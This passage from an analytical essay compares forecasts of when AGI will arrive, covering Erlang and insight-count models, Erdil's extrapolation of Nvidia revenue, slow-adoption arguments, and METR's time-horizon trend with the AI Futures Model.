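With enough computing power, one might avoid the need for ideas by rerunning something like evolution, which produced general intelligence without anyone understanding how. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would work eventually, but he expects the first attempts to produce nothing of interest, because designing an artificial world in which intelligence keeps developing is itself a hard conceptual problem. Shortcuts that save computation might also remove whatever made evolution work.

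One commenter on the essay drew the opposite conclusion from evolution, arguing that if blind mutation and selection found every necessary component, there can't be very many independent and extremely difficult ones, and that LLMs show people can reproduce some of them far faster than evolution did. Another pointed out that tinkering often succeeds without theory when new parts have just become available, as they have in AI. On that view, the estimate should start to fall once larger models stop bringing new abilities, or after a year or two without a significant breakthrough. Both comments weaken the claim that AGI must wait for deep understanding, but neither commenter estimates how many components are still missing.

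### The demand to justify the induction

In the 2025 dialogue, Benson-Tilsen tried to reconstruct how people become confident that AGI is close. In his account, they see AI systems keep mastering new tasks, though they may grant that the systems are still much worse at truly creative work. They then extrapolate from the successes and conclude that current research will soon produce systems that succeed at creative work too. He asked what justifies this extrapolation.

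Several premises could fill the gap. The tasks that AI masters might be getting steadily more creative, or AI might already be fully creative. Or uncreative AI might help human researchers find the remaining ideas quickly. Each claim needs different evidence, and he complains that people who expect AGI soon rarely say which one they rely on.

Two comparisons show what he thinks can go wrong. Someone who saw the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight could extend the series and predict a team that will pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become enormously more powerful, but only after people invented alternatives to bigger teams of horses. Similarly, with search engines, a computer that once could not write a line of verse could suddenly display a poem by a leading poet after a few keystrokes. Anyone who saw this only as a jump in computers' abilities would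 have badly overestimated what came next, because people had written the poems.

He suspects that something similar explains the rise of LLMs. Demski had compared AI progress to water rising behind a dam. Nobody knows how high the dam is, but the water has risen from an inch to several feet, so Demski thought it made sense to worry. Benson-Tilsen answered that the water came from a second dam upstream, which stands for humanity's accumulated writing. That dam is now fully open, so its opening can't explain further rises. Other dams may open, but he doesn't know how many there are or when they will. Demski replied that the water from upstream was still arriving and might be enough to burst another dam, by letting AI gather and apply the scattered results of human research.

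The demand for a justification is fair, but a forecaster who says the trend will break before AGI needs one too. Benson-Tilsen's justification is a general expectation that minds are complicated and take many ideas to build. That may well be right, but he has not measured it.

### Whether anyone can date an undiscovered idea

The philosopher Karl Popper made a general argument against forecasts of this kind in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. Popper was attacking the belief, which he associated with Marx among others, that history follows laws showing where society is heading. He did not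 rule out more limited forecasts, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will occur under certain conditions.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue*, repeats an example he credits to Popper. A Stone Age forecaster predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster invents it by explaining it.

The example shows why nobody can list the ideas missing from AI. Anyone who could describe them fully would already have them. But a timeline requires only a date, and forecasters define AGI by what it can do rather than how it works. The Stone Age forecaster had no notion of a wheel but could have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Similarly, AI Impacts did not need to know any of the proofs to estimate the base rate at which mathematicians resolve open conjectures.

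Popper's argument does not support distant dates over near ones. Someone who says the missing ideas will take fifty years is predicting the growth of knowledge just as much as someone who says five. The argument also does not show that any ideas are missing. Someone who believes known methods will lead to AGI once companies build larger computers is forecasting engineering and investment, and could be right without having foreseen any discovery. Popper's argument does give forecasters a reason to treat the number of missing ideas as unknown and to express their forecasts as probabilities.

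### A model with an unknown number of ideas

Benson-Tilsen suggested that a model of his view might start from a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long it takes for a fixed number of events to happen one after another at a constant average rate.

Suppose that k ideas remain, that each takes ten years to find on average, and that work on each can begin only when researchers have found the one before. The chance that they have found them all within t years is

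P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10) × [1 + t/10 + (t/10)²/2! + … + (t/10)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

The part after the minus sign is the chance that researchers have found fewer than k ideas by then. If nobody knows k, a forecaster can calculate the formula's result for each possible value and take a weighted average. The last row of the table treats every value of k from one to five as equally likely.

| Ideas remaining | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
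|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 63% | 86% | 99% |
| 2 | 9% | 26% | 59% | 96% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 8% | 32% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 14% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 5% | 56% |
| Unknown, from 1 to 5 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 82% |

The average in the last row rises by about two percentage points a year for the first two decades, because new ideas arrive at a rate of one every ten years and each of the first five has a one in five chance of being the last one needed. The median wait is about 26 years.

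Nearly four-fifths of the 10% chance of AGI within five years comes from the case in which only one idea is missing. If three or more are missing, AGI within five years is very unlikely. A forecast for the next five years therefore depends almost entirely on how likely the forecaster thinks it is that researchers are one idea away (or already have everything they need, a case the table leaves out). Whether the longest plausible path has five steps or eight matters much less.

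The hazard rate in this model rises, unlike in Davidson's prior with calendar years as trials. It starts at 2% and reaches about 2.5% after ten years and 3.1% after twenty. A decade without AGI suggests that k was not very small, which lowers the hazard rate, but researchers have probably also found some of the missing ideas in that decade, which raises it. With at most five ideas to find, the second effect is larger.

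The inputs are illustrative, and changing them changes the dates considerably. If k is equally likely to be anything from one to ten, the chance falls to 5% within five years and 20% within twenty, and the median wait is about 50 years. Counted from 2023, that median is close to Benson-Tilsen's 2075, although the model gives 10% to 15% for the first 10 to 15 years, somewhat more than he did. If each idea takes five years on average instead of ten, every wait is half as long, so the original mixture gives 20% within five years and 40% within ten. Benson-Tilsen would also want the rate to depend on how many people are doing original research. He regards that number as mostly a social question and doesn't know how to predict it.

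### The Median Group's count of insights

The Median Group, a research organisation, tried to base such a model on data. Its model assumes AI advances through insights, meaning gains in understanding that let a system do more without using more resources. The group collected past discoveries that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1990s neural-network design for handling sequences such as text, and fitted a straight line to the growth in their number since 1945. The user estimates what fraction of the necessary insights researchers probably already have, or accepts a Pareto curve, and the model extends the line to estimate dates.

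Epoch AI reviewed the leading timeline models using forecasts from 2022. It reported that, under the insights model, the chance of transformative AI or AGI is 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. These figures are approximate because Epoch AI filled gaps in some models' results with a fitted curve.

The late median depends heavily on the Pareto curve, which has the same form as the one for waiting times in the previous section, with insights in place of years. If researchers have n insights and still don't have AGI, the chance that it needs more than x in total is (n/x)^α. If the count began at zero in 1945, an α slightly above 0.2 roughly reproduces Epoch AI's figures. With an α this low, AGI could easily need ten or twenty times as many insights as researchers have found so far. With an α of 1, the chance of AGI by 2100 would be around a half. Forecasters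 can use the historical list of discoveries to estimate how fast insights arrive, but not how many AGI needs, and the forecast depends mainly on the number needed.

The straight line may also not hold, because discoveries could slow down if researchers have already made the easy ones, or speed up as the field grows. Deciding which discoveries are as significant as the LSTM also takes judgement. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five models of AI timelines by how far they trusted them, they gave this one 3% of the total weight on average and Davidson's 28%.

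The Erlang example and the insights model both assume that AGI requires ideas that are still missing, but one gives a 40% chance of AGI within twenty years and the other gives 8% by 2050. Most of the gap comes from the maximum number of missing ideas each allows. Believing that ideas are missing leads to a distant date only if the forecaster also gives substantial weight to there being many of them, or to each one taking a long time.

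### Demski's replies

Before the dialogue, Demski's median date for superintelligence was decades away if he had last spoken to Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away if he had last spoken to Kokotajlo. He entered the dialogue with a probability of 50% to 60% that AGI, by which he meant a general intelligence that rapidly improves itself, would arrive by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen said he would hardly have argued at length over 15%, but he could not see what justified a figure above 50%.

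A listener at an earlier live debate between the two had compared Demski's reasoning to a game of whack-a-mole. The listener argued that since Demski had to suggest a new fix for each weakness of LLMs that Benson-Tilsen named, he ought to expect further weaknesses that nobody had named yet. Demski accepted the comparison but thought it worked in his favour. He argued that capability researchers who fail can try again, whereas in AI safety the first problem people miss might be fatal. Capability researchers also usually find out quickly whether something works, so they don't need to understand intelligence in advance if they can keep fixing one weakness after another.

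Demski also pointed to what AI companies had done when a method approached its limits. LLMs at first learned only to imitate human text, which limited them at best to things that people can write down in large quantities. With ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI added training on human ratings of the model's answers. This raised the limit to the quality that people can recognise, which is higher than the quality they can produce. "Reasoning" models followed in September 2024. They practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, so human performance no longer sets the limit on those problems. The companies had made two major changes of method in about four years, and Demski saw no reason why they should not make more.

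His third reply was that AI can accelerate progress before it matches people at everything. It needs only the skills that speed up AI research, mainly programming and carrying out long tasks independently. Demski believes that AI research has for decades had too few people to turn ideas into working systems. A professor may have a plan that would take several generations of graduate students thirty years to carry out. If AI cut that to a few weeks, researchers could test all the neglected ideas and combine the good ones, even if AI contributed no original ideas.

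Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI would speed up research somewhat, but thought it unlikely to more than double the speed of the part that leads to AGI. He has in mind ideas that most researchers never have, and that a lucky one has once. Ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many. He also doubted that the leading companies were looking for such ideas. If they weren't, it would hardly matter if they worked three times faster. He put the chance that their current line of work would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4%.

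Demski questioned the comparison with once-in-a-lifetime discoveries. A programmer can often make an algorithm ten or a hundred times faster by finding a few improvements, and AI seemed to him closer to that kind of work. The BabyLM Challenge had also changed his mind about whether LLMs fundamentally need so much data. Researchers in the challenge trained language models on about as much text as a person encounters, and the models matched OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 after some design changes and more passes over the same text. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, since GPT-2 was far behind the models of 2025. Demski answered that the budgets were small and that a larger, similar effort might reach GPT-4's level. The result undercuts the claim that such networks can't learn language from human amounts of data, but it doesn't show whether they could learn to do science that way.

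By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate for an intelligence explosion before 2030 to about 30%. He thought it would require one or two more major changes of method, unless larger models alone were enough before the money for them ran out around 2028. If larger training runs were the only change, he would have given superintelligence by July 2030 no more than a 10% chance, even if the runs were 568 times larger.

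So Demski, too, was mostly relying on new ideas. He expected them to be about as hard to find as the two that companies had recently found, whereas Benson-Tilsen expected them to be much harder. If changes of method come every two years on average, the Erlang formula gives a 92% chance of at least one more within five years and a 71% chance of at least two. Demski's 30% therefore reflects considerable doubt about whether one or two would be enough. Neither had good data on how often such ideas arrive. Demski's estimate rests on only two changes of method, and Benson-Tilsen's rate of at most one great idea in a lifetime is an impression from the history of science.

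Benson-Tilsen did name some results that he did not expect from LLMs within a few years of early 2025. He did not expect an LLM to do insightful science on its own, or to produce by itself many new concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those of their colleagues. He also did not expect a model to match the LLMs of the time after learning from 300 times less data. He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less, and explained that the amount of data he meant was roughly ten times the books a well-read person reads by age 40.

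## The case that progress slows before the goal is reached

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who was formerly at Epoch AI, argues for long timelines without assuming that AI research is missing necessary ideas. He accepts that extending the most relevant trend puts the automation of remote work within about a decade, but he expects the trend to slow before then. He argues that growth this fast usually slows, and he doubts that AI can speed up its own development much until it has spread through the economy.

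### Extending Nvidia's revenue

People who expect AGI soon often argue that AI has improved so much in five years that little can be left to do. In April 2025, Erdil replied that they are extrapolating a trend without saying which one. No benchmark measures how close AI is to automating remote work, so people extrapolate from their impression of how clever the systems seem. Nobody knows how clever a system must seem before it can do most jobs. Labour's share of the US economy can be measured, but extending that series would give a timeline of a century or more.

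He settled on the revenue of Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, which publishes its results every quarter and sells to large technology companies as well as AI labs. For the threshold, he estimated what the world pays for work that people could do from home:

1. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. That comes to about $7.4 trillion a year.
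2. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion.
3. In most other countries such jobs make up a smaller share of wages, so Erdil lowered the figure to $20 trillion.

Since early 2023, Nvidia's revenue had grown in a nearly straight line, with the annualised figure rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion a year, compared with 7 to 8 years if growth were exponential.

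Erdil thought the straight line much too pessimistic and preferred a curve between the two. Under linear growth, the growth rate halves each time revenue doubles. On Erdil's curve it falls by only about 30%, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. This fits his median of about 20 years, but the date depends heavily on the starting speed. In late 2024, Nvidia's revenue still had to double a little over seven times. That would take about 28 years if the first doubling took a year, and about 21 if it took nine months.

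Erdil's conclusion that the date is decades away holds only if growth slows substantially. He wrote that the exact 30% did not matter because any slowdown would be enough, but if the growth rate fell by 10% per doubling and the first doubling took a year, revenue would reach the threshold in about ten years.

Erdil's precedent for a slowdown is the internet. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Growth became about ten times slower after the dotcom boom ended. By Erdil's count, revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. The internet shows that a decade of steady doubling can end abruptly, but it is a single case, and Erdil picked it because its growth slowed. He does not expect AI to stall permanently in the same way, since AI that automated much of the economy could pay for its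 own expansion.

Erdil gave a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years, because growth would be enough to achieve this if it did not slow. Together with a median of 20 years, that implies a nearly constant hazard rate of about 3.5% a year.

### Which curve revenue has followed

Nvidia's revenue was $57.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025, up 62% on a year earlier, which implies about $35 billion in the same quarter of 2024. In the quarter to October 2026, it reported $115.8 billion, up 103%. The table starts each curve from the 2024 figure.

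| Path from late 2024 | Revenue in the quarter to October 2026 | Time from late 2024 to $20 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, adding $5 billion to each quarter's revenue | $75 billion | About 250 years |
| Growth rate falls 30% per doubling, first doubling takes a year | $114 billion | About 28 years |
| Doubling every year | $141 billion | About 7 years |
| Actual revenue | $116 billion | – |

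Nvidia's revenue has clearly left the straight line. Its level in October 2026 is almost exactly what the middle curve predicts. That curve has revenue growing 100% in the first year and 62% in the second, but Nvidia's growth came in the reverse order. In the most recent year, revenue therefore followed the exponential, and growth sped up when Erdil expected it to slow.

The middle curve's date depends on when the slowdown begins. At its October 2026 rate of about $463 billion a year, Nvidia's revenue would have to double 5.4 times to reach $20 trillion. If it doubles every year, it gets there in early 2032. If the slowdown starts now and the next doubling takes a year, it gets there in late 2040. The same curve started in 2024 gave a date of about 2052.

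A slowdown may be beginning. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, but that quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Revenue per week would grow by about 4%, after growing 20% in the quarter before. For the same quarter a year earlier, Nvidia had forecast growth of 14%. But the new forecast excludes any sales of data centre processors to China, and Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, which suggests that the company is preparing for much more growth.

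Nvidia's revenue is also an imperfect measure of what AI can do, because it records what companies spend on chips in the hope of future income. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report* that a long-running Stanford study of AI concluded that the technology "is not yet paying its way". If customers never earn enough from their chips, spending could fall even while the systems improve. The threshold could also be too high, since AI able to do all remote work might sell for far less than the wages it replaced. This hardly matters on an exponential curve, because halving the threshold brings the date forward by only one doubling time.

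### Experiments, data and computing power

Many forecasts of AGI within a few years rely on a software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI takes over AI research and improves its own software, which makes it better at research, all on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Earlier revenue growth would be a poor guide to what came next. Erdil gave three reasons to doubt this scenario.

Research involves more than writing code and reasoning about results. It happens in messy workplaces full of details that such forecasts leave out, so he didn't expect automating it to be much easier than automating remote work in general. Research also needs experiments and data. If AI greatly increased the amount of thinking that goes into research but the supply of chips for experiments stayed the same, researchers would have far more hypotheses than they could test. Many of the most important software improvements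 also seem to work only in very large systems, so software progress might slow if computing power stopped growing, even with unlimited researchers.

Erdil called these arguments "not very strong" and thought that if they failed, a software-only singularity was about as likely as not. He gave about a 10% chance that within ten years software progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. Evidence since then counts somewhat against his view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points to signs that AI is already dramatically speeding up research at the leading labs.

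Erdil's other argument is about the cost of running AI once it exists. Computers usually do a newly automated task far faster and more cheaply than people, but he argues that their advantage may be smaller for whole jobs. He appeals to Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things people do effortlessly, such as seeing and moving, are harder for machines than things people find difficult, such as arithmetic. Evolution has had a long time to make human brains efficient at the first kind of task and almost none for the second. By Erdil's estimates, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the online research done by OpenAI's Deep Research agent. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on tasks that suit the brain better.

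He concludes that the first AI systems able to do all remote work will need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people they replace. The world's brains give a natural benchmark. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, eight billion of them perform about 10²⁵. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in 20 years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy

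3 × 10²⁰ × 10¹³ ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 10²⁶ operations per second

or about ten times the capacity of all human brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data centre chips together managed about 4 × 10²¹, the equivalent of four million brains.

This calculation partly repeats the assumption about revenue, so it is not fully independent support for the 20-year median. Getting from four million brains to eight billion takes about 11 doublings, which would end around the end of 2035 if the stock of chips doubled every year. The date moves into the 2040s only if spending slows. The estimate for a single brain is also very uncertain, and Erdil admits that AI workers would have advantages over people. A company can train one model and run many copies of it, and can use them first in place of its most productive staff.

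He answers that such advantages already exist and have not yet made AI unusually productive. In early 2025 the AI industry earned around $10,000 a year for each H100 (Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time) or equivalent, which is roughly the world's output per person. The figure had stayed about the same since ChatGPT appeared, even though the models had improved enormously. Companies had increased their revenue by adding chips.

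### Hofstadter's law and measured trends

Habryka, Cotra and colleagues debated slowdowns in more general terms in their *AI Timelines* dialogue of November 2023. Hofstadter's law, a joke by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, holds that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Cotra told Kokotajlo, who then expected remote work to be automatable in four years, that his timetable allowed little time for such delays. Erdil made the same objection to Cotra's estimate of 13 years.

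Kokotajlo asked whether they would multiply the wait or just add about three years. Erdil said he would multiply for any forecast unless he had strong subject-specific reasons not to. Kokotajlo answered that the law describes the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, which affects forecasters who imagine a series of steps and estimate the time for each. He said that nobody looks at decades of steady improvement in computer chips and halves the slope to allow for unexpected trouble.

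A measured trend already includes the effects of failed experiments and late deliveries in the years it covers, so lowering its slope to allow for such setbacks would count them twice. The trend may still slow, as growth in internet revenue did, but a forecaster who expects this needs a specific cause, such as a shortage of money or chips, rather than a general rule that projects suffer setbacks.

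Erdil is right wherever the forecast depends on imagined steps, and every extrapolation includes some. The forecaster has to decide how far the series must go before AI can do the job, and nobody has observed that threshold. If the true threshold is ten times higher than the forecaster thought and revenue doubles every year, the mistake makes the forecast a little over three years too early, so adding is correct. On Erdil's middle curve, where the later doublings take decades, the same mistake adds about 70 years. Whether to add or multiply therefore depends mostly on whether growth slows, which was the original disagreement.

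Kokotajlo's own forecast was only partly a trend extrapolation. He said his earliest scenarios were the most exposed to the planning fallacy. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, and had doubled the wait to reach a median of 2027. He was willing to add a few more years, but thought it very implausible that he should add fifteen.

### How Erdil's forecast has moved

Erdil's 40-year median in 2023 combined two different views. He gave a 50% chance that models driven mainly by computing power, such as Davidson's, would capture most of what mattered. If he had been sure of them, he would have agreed with Cotra's 13 years. If they were wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI, and would fall back on the long waits typical of technologies that people think possible but have no concrete plan for building. His case for distant dates rested on this second view, which gave his forecast a very long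 tail, with a one in three chance of a wait of more than 75 years and a one in five chance of more than 175.

Kokotajlo pressed Erdil on why ordinary engineering should need another 30 years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300. Erdil replied that his median mostly reflected the odds he would intuitively accept in a bet. But he found it hard to believe that the problem would remain unsolved after 300 years of better hardware and software.

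| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median wait | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 40 years | About 2063 |
| April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 20 years | About 2045 |
| November 2026 | Full automation | About 14 years | 2040 |

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo published on November 27, contains Erdil's latest estimate. Patel reports that Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo sees more than 50%. In the conversation, Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance of a software-only singularity over the next three years and called this his main disagreement with Kokotajlo. He still doubts it because he sees a lack of evidence that the feedback loop would continue for long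 on fixed resources. But a year and a half earlier, he had given a similar event only about a 10% chance over a decade.

If such an explosion would also bring full automation, Erdil's new numbers imply a hazard rate of about 10% a year until 2029 and about 4% a year from then until 2040. His 2025 numbers implied a nearly flat rate. He now considers a sudden early arrival a real possibility, but expects a long wait if it doesn't happen.

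Erdil's median date has moved about 23 years earlier in three years. With a constant hazard rate, it would have moved three years later. Both of his revisions were towards earlier dates, which suggests that his earlier forecasts gave too much weight to slow progress. A commenter on the 2023 dialogue had already said that AI was developing substantially faster than in the scenario Erdil then called his median world. However, the forecasts are for slightly different milestones, and one person's revisions can't show that 2040 is also too late.

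Some of what he now expects soon would have surprised him in 2023. That year, Cotra asked him to imagine an AI that had trained on other kinds of video game and became decent at its first shooting game after about an hour of play. He said that seeing this in 2025 would probably move him substantially towards her dates. He now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, by next year. This is a slightly different test, because a system might win without learning quickly.

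### Slow adoption

AI could also keep improving at full speed while its effects arrive slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world over decades. They restated their core argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describing a long chain of causes between a more capable system and any effect on society. They argued that benefits and harms come when people put a system to use, and that this would remain true even if AI learned to improve itself.

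Each step from a new AI method to its widespread use can only happen so fast. Developers must turn the method into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must then rearrange their work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the jobs inside them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan noted that about 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Slow adoption can also hold back the technology when AI has to learn from real-world use, as self-driving cars did for decades.

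In the latest form of the argument, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They treat such bottlenecks as problems to work on, and ask, for instance, whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing.

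This argument is about transformative AI, which forecasters define by its effects, so someone could accept all of it and still expect AGI before 2030. Kapoor and colleagues do make one claim about AI's abilities, which is that the gap is growing between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended work. In their own trial, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

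It is hard to say how much time adoption adds. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) described AI as "a rounding error in everyday life" and thought the current changes could take a century. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil expected that even perfect digital copies of a productive person would take time to transform the economy, because people would not start using them at once. But his median estimate for the delay was only a few years, with perhaps a decade at most.

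## The case for extrapolating measured progress

Davidson's prior excludes all measurements of AI systems, and Erdil's long median timeline depends on a slowdown that had not clearly appeared by late 2026. Forecasters who expect AGI soon mostly extrapolate measured progress.

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which the evaluator METR has estimated for models going back to 2019. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. Another measure is the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, which the AI Futures Project put at about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing about fourfold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

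### Why a trend might outweigh a reference class

These series measure AI directly, while a reference class relies on evidence about other things. With calendar years as trials, Davidson's annual chance of AGI fell slightly between 2019 and 2026, and it would have fallen by the same amount if AI systems had gained no new abilities in those years. How long other technologies took is weak evidence about whether systems that can do a day's work will soon be able to do a year's work.

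A measured trend also includes the effects of past setbacks, as Kokotajlo argued about Hofstadter's law, and it deserves more weight the longer it has held. As a rule of thumb, the AI Futures Project expects a trend to continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. This is Gott's rule, which gave a median wait of another 70 years when applied to AGI research. Applied to the seven-year-old trend in time horizons, it gives an even chance that the trend will last at least another seven years. Even at the slow pace of one doubling every seven months, there would be twelve more doublings in that time, enough to raise a horizon of 27 hours to 55 working years.

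The two results conflict, but the trend seems the better guide to the next few years. It measures how fast AI is improving, while the 70-year record shows only that nobody has yet built transformative AI. However, the trend is as likely to stop early as to continue. The AI Futures Project says it would never confidently extend the trend for thirty years.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The calculation has three steps, which *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* sets out:

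1. Human experts attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks, and METR estimates how its chance of success falls as the human time rises.
3. The time horizon is the human time at which the chance of success is 50%.

A note on the method by METR (2026) gives the formulas. On a task that takes a human t hours, the fitted chance of success is

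P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls off on longer tasks. The horizon for any other success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 27 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as h, or just under 7 hours. If β is 0.6, it is a tenth as long, or 2.7 hours, and would have to grow tenfold to reach 27 hours, which takes 3.3 more doublings.

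A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take humans, which is a measure of their difficulty. The system may finish them much sooner.

### How fast time horizons are growing

METR first published the series in March 2025, when the best systems had a horizon of about an hour. That horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months on average. This is only a rough check because the tasks have changed since 2025, but it also gives a doubling time much shorter than seven months.

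The doubling time has shortened in stages. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's estimate of 3.6 months is about 110 days. A forecaster therefore has to choose which period's rate to extrapolate.

The recent pace may have had a temporary cause, which is one reason to extrapolate from the slower, older one. From 2024, AI companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a system practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. They could do this quickly because reinforcement learning had been using little of their computing power. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expected a return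 to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

Progress had not slowed by November 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year, so the pace had changed little during 2026. That looks more like a new, steeper exponential than a curve that keeps accelerating, although one year of data can't settle the question.

### From 27 hours to a work-year

If AI needs a time horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, to take over some kind of work, the horizon must grow about 74-fold from 27 hours. That is log₂(74) ≈ 6.2 doublings, which would take about 22 months (until autumn 2028) at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 43 months (until mid-2030) at seven months per doubling.

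The choice of a work-year is a guess, and Kokotajlo has wondered whether a month would be enough or whether it would take a hundred years. Even this uncertainty has a limited effect on an exponential curve. A hundred years is 1,200 times as long as a month, but that is only about ten doublings, which would take three years at the current pace or six at the older one.

The shape of the curve matters more. In the table, the first doubling takes 3.6 months in every row except the second.

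| Path of the doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) | 40-year career (80,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3.6 months | 9 months | 22 months | 42 months |
| Stays at 7 months | 18 months | 43 months | 81 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 9 months | 17 months | 25 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 10 months | 29 months | 72 months |
| Each doubling takes 40% more time | 13 months | 64 months | 36 years |

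The last row applies to time horizons the slowdown that Erdil expected in revenue. The four curves that start at 3.6 months differ by only about four months for a work-month, but they range from two to 36 years for a whole career. Extrapolation therefore gives a fairly narrow range for the next few doublings and a very wide one for a threshold far beyond them.

An S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off, is particularly hard to rule out. In the standard logistic version, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the series has reached, so at a tenth of the ceiling it is only 10% below its starting value. Few measurements of the doubling time are precise enough to detect a change that small. A ceiling of 270 hours, or about seven working weeks, would therefore be almost undetectable when the horizon is 27 hours, although it would keep AI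 from ever reaching a work-year. At the current pace the horizon would reach 270 hours in about a year, so a ceiling that low should soon be detectable, though a higher one could go undetected for longer.

A ceiling on AI progress isn't necessarily likely. Some limit, such as money or chips, would have to cause it, and human ability isn't an obvious limit, since AI systems have already passed it on many tasks. But the smoothness of measured progress so far is weak evidence against a later slowdown.

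Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, so that every tenfold increase in time is an equal step. Fithian dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

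So some of the earlier growth in time horizons took less improvement than it seemed to. But the best systems had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the flat stretch can't explain why growth has been so fast since then. Fithian's fit also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did. He recommends reading time horizons alongside plots that show whether the scale still holds, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

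### How the AI Futures Model works

A simple extrapolation assumes that the causes of progress keep growing as before. The AI Futures Model, released at the end of 2025, represents some of those causes separately. It works in roughly these steps:

1. The forecaster enters projections of the leading AI company's computing power and research staff. The standard projections allow for slower growth in both.
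2. The model combines computing power and better software into "effective compute". If new software needs only half the computing power to reach the same result, effective compute doubles.
3. It extends METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The forecaster chooses the threshold, expressed as an 80% time horizon, and how the doublings change as horizons lengthen.
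4. As AI takes over more of the coding, researchers can set up experiments faster, which improves the software and raises effective compute sooner. A limited supply of chips for experiments holds this feedback back, as does the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
5. After the automated coder, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. When AI matches the best human researcher at this, it counts as a superhuman AI researcher.
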